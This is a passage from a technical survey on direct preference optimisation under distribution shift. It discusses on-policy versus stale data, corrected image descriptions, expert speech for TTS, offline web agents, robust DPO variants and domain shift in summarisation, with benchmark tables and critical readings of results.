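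On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the on-policy version quickly learned to write shorter solutions and kept its accuracy. The other version's solutions became only slightly shorter, and its accuracy fell substantially. Stale data can therefore do harm even when the loss uses no rejected responses, but this comparison doesn't measure how much it harms DPO.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) attributes part of DPO's weakness to a lack of exploration, because a policy trained on fixed pairs cannot learn from better solutions it finds during training. One method in the survey, from Pang and colleagues (2024), repeatedly compares winning and losing chains of reasoning and adds a loss term that makes the winning chains more likely. Its success could come from new solutions found during training, the added loss term or both.

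### Corrected descriptions of images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and they typically err by describing things that are not there. The training data often pair the model's own flawed description with a corrected version. These pairs contain information the model lacks, but it might rarely write the corrected text itself.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, tried to make corrected text more probable under the model before applying DPO. They had LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, describe 4,800 images and GPT-4V revise the erroneous sentences with as few changes as possible. They then fine-tuned LLaVA on these revisions and on reference descriptions, and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO. The revised and reference descriptions were the chosen responses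 in the DPO pairs, and LLaVA's original descriptions were the rejected ones.

The table gives results on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with lists of the objects they contain. The hallucination rate is the percentage of descriptions with invented content, and coverage is the percentage of listed objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training | 7B, hallucination | 7B, coverage | 13B, hallucination | 13B, coverage |
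|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

The combination clearly reduced hallucination more than either step alone. It is less clear whether fine-tuning made DPO more effective. For the 7B model, DPO lowered the rate by 12.1 points without prior fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the two effects were roughly additive. For the 13B model, the reductions were 4.3 and 8.6 points, which suggests that fine-tuning did make DPO more effective.

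Results on a second benchmark, Object HalBench, are also mixed. DPO lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate by 32.7 points when applied to the original model, but by only 15.0 points when applied after fine-tuning. For the 13B model, the reductions were 18.3 and 15.0 points. As a share of the hallucinations present before DPO, the reduction was larger after fine-tuning in three of the four comparisons. The combined version also trained for two more epochs, which may explain some of its advantage.

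Yang and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO can never learn a chosen response to which the reference model gives almost no probability. In their measurements, DPO alone barely changed the likelihood of heavily revised descriptions. Yet it cut the 7B model's hallucination rate by a third. Corrections can therefore be useful even if the model never learns to reproduce them. The rejected descriptions were the model's own, so DPO could make the errors in them less likely without making the corrected text much more likely.

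Training only on a model's own descriptions has a different limitation. If both descriptions in a pair invent the same dog, preferring one of them doesn't teach the model that the dog isn't there. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, RLAIF-V, an earlier method that trains on pairs of the model's own descriptions, had a hallucination rate of 16.2% with 16,000 samples, while their method had a rate of 11.6% with 4,800. However, their loss also includes one term that makes the chosen description depend more on the image and another that keeps its likelihood from falling. Without these two terms, their method also had a rate of 16.2%, so the improvement required changes to the loss as well as corrected data.

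Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach with P²-DPO, which uses no outside corrections. The model writes the chosen description when shown a close-up of the relevant part of the image, and the rejected one when that area is partly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts descriptions of clean and noisy images. They compared the method with ordinary DPO trained on human-corrected pairs, again using AMBER's hallucination rate.

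| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 39.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO on human-corrected pairs | 34.5 | 39.5 | 29.3 |
| P²-DPO on the model's own pairs | 26.7 | 38.2 | 24.9 |

These results seem to favour on-policy data, but P²-DPO also changes what the pairs compare and adds an extra loss and a weighting scheme. When Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time for LLaVA, the rate rose to 33.6% or 34.7% with only one kind of pair. With both kinds but without the extra loss, it was 33.1%. All three versions still trained on the model's own descriptions, and none was far from the 34.5% for human-corrected pairs. (The full method scored 29.3% in these tests, not the 26.7% in the main comparison.)

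Another baseline, V-DPO, reached 27.3% with preference data from the same human-corrected dataset but a different loss from ordinary DPO. The human corrections were therefore not too unlikely under the model to be useful. In this comparison, the loss and the content of the pairs may have mattered more than who wrote them.

### Expert speech for a smaller model

A text-to-speech system must say the right words in the right voice, but there are many acceptable ways to say them. Modern systems represent speech as tokens, so DPO applies to them as it does to text models. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested DPO on two such systems, along with Zhou and colleagues' WPO, which weights each pair by how probable its responses are under the policy.

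The two systems were CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. The chosen response was an expert version of each sentence, either a human recording or speech from the larger model Qwen3-TTS. The rejected response was the trained model's own version. The expert version always counted as better, so no judge compared the two.

The main measure was the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, so lower is better. The table shows results for two test sets, LibriTTS and SEED, after two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$.

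| Model and expert | LibriTTS: before | DPO | WPO | SEED: before | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 | 4.27 | 6.33 | 6.58 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 | 4.27 | 2.60 | 3.29 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 | 4.27 | 5.25 | 4.58 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.77 |

WPO had a lower error rate than DPO in three of these eight comparisons, and in four of eight more that used a gradual training schedule. Most of the differences are small and have no error estimates, so the study doesn't show a consistent benefit from weighting. When using recordings nearly doubled GPT-SoVITS's error rate on LibriTTS, WPO made the increase smaller, but the model was still worse than before training.

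One possible reason is that the model had generated the rejected responses itself. In Zhou and colleagues' chat experiments, most of WPO's benefit came from weighting by the rejected response's probability. That weighting corrects much less when the policy has recently generated every rejected response.

The choice of expert mattered more than the choice between DPO and WPO. Both kinds of expert speech came from outside the trained model, but speech from Qwen3-TTS mostly improved the models, while recordings made them worse. The conversion to tokens partly explains this difference for CosyVoice. Recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility when Vu and colleagues converted them to CosyVoice's tokens and back, so they were already mediocre training examples before DPO began. Speech from Qwen3-TTS kept its advantage, with an error rate of 2.9% after conversion compared with 4.2%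 for CosyVoice's own speech.

After DPO, CosyVoice's error rate rose when the expert speech came from recordings and fell when it came from Qwen3-TTS. Changes in likelihood did not distinguish the two cases, since the model's average log-probability of the expert speech fell by a little over 0.3 per token in both.

Vu and colleagues also tried APO-zero and NCA, two losses that treat the chosen and rejected responses separately instead of using only the gap between them. These were more stable. With recordings and $\beta = 0.01$, the value Zhou and colleagues used for chat, CosyVoice's error rate on LibriTTS rose to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO, but stayed below 3.8% with APO-zero and NCA.

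The gradual schedule resembled InCo-DPO, in which one model continues a response that another began. In the first epoch, the chosen speech began with the expert's tokens and ended with the trained model's. The second epoch used complete expert speech and newly generated rejected responses. This reduced the harm from recordings, but for CosyVoice with Qwen3-TTS, the second epoch raised the error rate by about one point under both DPO and WPO.

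The new rejected responses may have contributed to this. They came from a model that had just improved, yet they were all still labelled as worse. Vu and colleagues suggest that training on such pairs may discourage what the model has just learned. They could not isolate the cause, because the second epoch also changed the chosen responses and reset the optimiser. Even so, newly sampled responses need to be judged afresh, and always labelling the expert's response as better becomes less reliable as the model gets closer to the expert.

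### Agents that search the web

A research agent answers a question through a series of searches and page visits. Its response is a trajectory of its reasoning, its actions and the information it finds. Response shift can build up over the trajectory, because a different first search leads to different pages and therefore to different later decisions. New trajectories are also expensive to collect, since each one requires live searches.

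In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent entirely offline. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful trajectories from stronger models. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each training question several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per question and about 21,000 in total. The pairs were on-policy at the start of DPO and became less so as the agent changed.

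The table compares the agent with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. Scores are the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
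| WebExplorer-8B, online training | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The text-only version of GAIA has 103 questions, so the gain on GAIA is four more correct answers. The setup also affects the scores. In a separate test with a context of 128,000 tokens, OffSeeker scored 56.3% on GAIA, 4.8 points above the main result. Still, DPO improved the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions on both benchmarks tested, so the benefit is probably real.

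OffSeeker and WebExplorer each lead on three benchmarks, which shows that an agent trained offline can be competitive. However, the comparison cannot show what online training would have added to OffSeeker, because the two systems differ in their training questions and fine-tuning data as well as in how they were sampled.

Comparing other agents before and after online training is more informative, because each comparison is within one system. In scores collected by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 improved from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 66.0% to 74.1% on GAIA. DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7% to 15.1% on BrowseComp-ZH and gained three points on XBench. Online training can therefore add far more than DPO added to OffSeeker, or almost nothing. The agents differ too much for these results to show why the gains vary.

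Cost is the main argument for the offline approach. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues ran 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent, which cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes per step. They list OffSeeker's cost as zero, but that figure leaves out the searches needed to create the preference pairs. Each question yielded at most four pairs, so the 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 trajectories. At the GRPO run's cost per trajectory, that comes to about $140. Other teams can reuse these pairs without paying for the searches again, which they can't do with the online samples.

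## When prompts or preferences change after training

A model can serve its users badly even if its training responses matched the policy exactly. Later users may ask about different subjects or prefer different kinds of answer, and sampling new responses from the policy does not provide information about those changes.

A model that captures people's preferences on every prompt can still perform well when the mix of prompts changes. But if the preferences themselves change, even a model that fits the old labels perfectly will be wrong.

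### An average that fits neither group

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a brief answer to a detailed one nine times out of ten, while the other 20% prefer the brief answer one time in ten. The pooled labels favour the brief answer 74% of the time, a rate that matches neither group. DPO fits a margin of $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, the policy makes the brief answer about 35,000 times as likely as the detailed one.

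If the minority later makes up 80% of the users, only 26% of judgements will favour the brief answer the model nearly always gives. Fresh samples would not reveal this, because the same annotators would again choose the brief answer 74% of the time. Importance weights would not help, since both groups judged the same two responses. A model could serve both groups if the prompt showed which kind of user was asking, but the prompt in this example does not include that information.

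### Training for the worst case nearby

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average loss on the data with the highest average loss over a set of similar distributions, called the uncertainty set:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\;D(P,\,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a prompt with two responses and a label, $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $P_0$ is the distribution the data came from, and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The radius $\rho$ limits how far the later distribution may lie from $P_0$, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO.

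In the two-group example, the uncertainty set can be all mixtures in which the minority's share is below some limit. The table shows the fitted margin and the average loss for three possible futures.

| Largest minority share guarded against | Margin | Loss if the share stays at 20% | Loss at 40% | Loss at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (ordinary DPO) | 1.05 | 0.573 | 0.740 | 1.075 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.629 | 0.680 | 0.784 |
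| 50% or more | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Protecting against a 40% share raises the loss by 0.056 if nothing changes and lowers it by 0.060 if the share does reach 40%. With a limit of 50% or more, the safest margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from these pairs. Lowering the worst-case loss does not necessarily change the answers much. At a margin of 0.32 and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy still produces the brief answer 96% of the time.

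*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for each plausible reward function, so that cases in which every policy does badly do not dominate training. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the differences between the chosen policy and its plausible rivals, whereas the usual worst-case guarantee depends on absolute coverage. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) treats the problem as a game and, under certain conditions, guarantees a minimum win rate for every set of preferences in the uncertainty set.

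### Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two versions of DPO that differ in the distance $D$. KLDPO uses the KL divergence. A distribution within a finite KL divergence of a dataset can contain only examples from that dataset, so the worst case is a reweighting of the existing pairs:

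$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\tau}\right).$$

KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, and a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger uncertainty set. The weights depend on how badly the model fits a label, not on how probable the responses are. In the two-group example, KLDPO's margin is $1.05/(1+1/\tau)$, which is 0.52 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.10 for $\tau = 0.1$.

The experiments used values of $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.1. By the formula, an extra loss of 0.1 multiplies a pair's weight by 2.7 at $\tau = 0.1$ and by 485 million at $\tau = 0.005$. Small values therefore concentrate training on the few pairs that the model fits worst. These pairs may reflect a minority's taste or labelling mistakes, and it is impossible to distinguish the two from the loss alone.

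WDPO (not to be confused with WPO) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average cost of changing one set of examples into another. Its uncertainty set can therefore include examples that are near the data but not in it. Xu and colleagues approximate the worst-case loss by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WDPO}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho_0\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}.$$

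The penalty is large when a slight change in the input would change the loss sharply. The theorem behind this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. That suits sampling error, but a real change in the users does not shrink when a team collects more preference pairs from the original users.

For policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, Xu and colleagues prove that the parameter error of both methods falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore requires 16 times as many preference pairs, rather than four times as many. The error is the distance from the best robust policy, not from the policy that later users would want. The bound also has large constants. For WDPO with $\beta = 0.1$, parameter vectors of length at most 1, ideal coverage and 63,000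 pairs, the bound on the squared error is about 8.2, although the squared distance between two such vectors cannot exceed 4.

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the earlier proof. The proof bounds the error of the loss at a fixed parameter setting, then applies that bound to a setting chosen from the same data. This step requires a bound that holds for all settings at once. Sahu and Wells supply such a bound and, under further conditions, prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for WDPO and KLDPO as well, so the slower rate came from the earlier proof and is not inherent to robustness.

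### Gains over a weak baseline

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on short texts scored by a simulated judge that mostly rewarded fear, then gradually changed the judge to reward anger more. DPO did best when the judge had changed little, but its reward fell as the change grew. The rewards for WDPO and KLDPO stayed nearly constant and were higher than DPO's under larger changes.

In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned from preferences based on two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test scores, including three not used in training. Because the starting model wrote the responses, these experiments test changes in preferences more than response shift.

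KLDPO's largest gains came on a public set of benchmarks. After training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses, KLDPO scored 22% to 24% on hard mathematics, compared with 3% for DPO, and 72% to 75% on following instructions, compared with 62%. KLDPO did worse than DPO on multi-step reasoning, scoring 34% to 36% compared with 44%.

However, Jian and Yang (2026) report in *TPO* that ordinary DPO, with the same starting model, scored 19.5% and 75.4% on the same mathematics and instruction tests. They used different prompts and trained for one epoch. The comparison suggests that DPO had damaged the model in Xu and colleagues' run, and that KLDPO mostly avoided the damage. That is useful, but these benchmarks measure general abilities, not how a model copes with new preferences.

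### Separate limits for groups, prompts and labels

One large uncertainty set can protect against changes that will never happen, so some methods allow only one part of the data to change. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) presents a version of DPO that guards against new mixtures of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only the labels as uncertain, on the grounds that more data will not settle people's disagreements.

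TPO, which Jian and Yang published in October 2026, sets separate limits on how much the shares of predefined groups may change, how far the prompts may move in the model's embedding space, and how likely each label is to be wrong (at most $\rho_S$). It keeps the response pairs fixed, so it does not address response shift.

The limit on labels has a simple form. For a margin $m$, the worst-case loss is

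$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho_S\max(m, 0),$$

which is lowest at $m = \log\big((1-\rho_S)/\rho_S\big)$ when $\rho_S$ is between 0 and 0.5. The target is 4.6 for $\rho_S = 0.01$ and 2.9 for $\rho_S = 0.05$, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin. IPO also has a finite target, but a much smaller one at usual settings. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho_S = 0.05$, the gap between the two log-ratios can still reach 29, compared with 5 for IPO at $\tau = 0.1$.

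Jian and Yang tested the method on a similar fear-and-anger task with six groups. They changed the group shares, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, moved the judge's preferences from 80% fear to 80% anger, or did all three. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly, averaged over three seeds.

| Change at test time | Qwen 0.5B: DPO | WDPO | TPO | Llama 1B: DPO | WDPO | TPO |
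|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| Prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| All three | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

When nothing changed after training, WDPO scored lower than DPO, by 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama. WDPO did better than DPO for Qwen under every kind of change, but it did no better for Llama under any of them.

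TPO had no such drawback, but it appears to have protected only Qwen against change. For Qwen, TPO's average advantage over DPO rose from 0.1 points without a change to 2.6 with one. For Llama, the advantage was larger without a change (1.8 points) than with one (1.1). The two model families differed in the same way in runs with 3-billion-parameter models, so TPO may have helped Llama mainly as a general regulariser.

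The component that perturbs prompts also protected Qwen better against changed preferences than the component designed for them (85.0% accuracy versus 83.3%). This again suggests a regularisation effect. Jian and Yang chose the limits using validation data without any shift, which may explain why robustness reduced accuracy so little on unshifted data. They found that setting the label limit too high reduced accuracy.

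These shifts were mild, since even DPO never lost more than about five points. Accuracy in ranking pairs is also a poor guide to the quality of a model's text, as several earlier experiments showed. On general benchmarks, Llama 1B averaged 28.3% with DPO, 28.0% with WDPO and 28.8% with TPO. TPO added about 15 minutes of training on two H100 processors in this setting, and a team using it must define groups and choose three limits.

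### Data written by people and models

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, consider datasets that mix good human answers with text from several models. They worry that a policy will learn the quirks of the synthetic text. Their correction differs from the importance weights used for response shift because it targets the distribution of responses that people prefer, not the policy's current output.

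Their method, DoRA, first trains small classifiers to recognise responses from the target distribution. If a classifier gives a response probability $c$, the odds $c/(1-c)$ estimate how much more common the response is in the target than in the other source. DoRA combines these odds into a bounded factor $h(z)$ for each training example and minimises

$$\lambda\log\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{h(z)\,\ell(z;\theta)}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

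As in KLDPO, a high loss increases an example's influence, but the factor reduces this effect for examples that look unlike the target. This is meant to stop outliers from dominating training.

Zhu and colleagues added two responses from a Mistral model to each original pair and tested three losses for ranking several responses at once. The table shows Mistral-7B's win rates against the datasets' preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4o.

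| Loss and task | Original loss | Worst-case training alone | Classifier weights alone | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for rankings, dialogue | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| DPO for rankings, summaries | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

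Worst-case training alone cut the win rate by 8 to 17 points in three of the six cases. Adding the classifiers prevented most of this drop. DoRA improved DPO by two to three points, close to the sampling error of about two points on 400 prompts.

On UltraFeedback, DoRA slightly lowered DPO's length-controlled win rate, from 18.8% to 18.3%. The dataset's chosen responses come from many models, so a classifier has no single target to recognise. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that DoRA's conservative approach may bring little benefit on clean data.

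### From Reddit posts to news articles

Robust losses are designed for changes that a team cannot observe, but often the team has prompts from the new setting and lacks only the labels. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this situation with five training objectives: the offline losses DPO, KTO and ORPO, and the online methods PPO and GRPO. In the main test, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles.

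The study also tried pseudo-labels. A larger "teacher" model answered prompts from the new setting. Its answer became the chosen response, and the dataset's original answer became the rejected one. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data | 59.6 | 36.1 |
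| DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| DPO on pseudo-labels for Reddit posts | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| DPO on pseudo-labels for news articles | 95.8 | 78.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 |

DPO's win rate fell by 32 points when it moved from Reddit posts to news articles. Pseudo-labelling Reddit posts raised its win rate on news by only 4.8 points, while pseudo-labelling news articles raised it by 20.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from data about the new setting rather than from the teacher's quality. Using a tenth of the news pseudo-labels gave a win rate of 77.1%, nearly as high as using all of them.

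These win rates probably overstate the improvement, because the human summary is always the rejected response in the pseudo-labelled pairs, and the test measures how often a model beats human summaries. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text also worked better than DPO, so the preference pairs were not essential to the improvement.

The summaries also became more uniform. About 10% of those from pseudo-labelled models followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.24 for DPO on Reddit preferences to below 0.1.

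In question answering, the models moved from engineering to cooking with almost no loss, partly because an ordinary judge found some answers helpful even when they treated cooking as an engineering problem. When the judge was instructed to penalise such answers, the win rate of DPO trained on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the win rate with pseudo-labels for cooking rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. A team that keeps its old judge may therefore not notice that its users' preferences have changed.

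Karouzos and colleagues did not test WDPO, TPO or DoRA, so the study cannot show how a robust loss compares with a small amount of data from the new setting.

### New samples judged by old standards

In the same study, online sampling alone did little to improve results on news. With a reward model trained on Reddit preferences, GRPO won 62.6% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.8% on news, where DPO won about as often (58.1%). Karouzos and colleagues credit online sampling for GRPO's gap between Reddit and news being far smaller than DPO's, but the gap was smaller because GRPO did worse than DPO on Reddit.

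Sahu and Wells also separate response shift from preference shift in their method, DRO-REBEL. It removes response shift by drawing both responses from the current policy in every round, but still trains against an uncertainty set because later users' preferences may differ from those reflected in the reward.

When Karouzos and colleagues ran GRPO with news articles as prompts and a reward model trained on the news pseudo-labels, the policy's win rate on news rose to 80.2%. The policy generated its own training responses in both runs, but only the second run used information about the new task.
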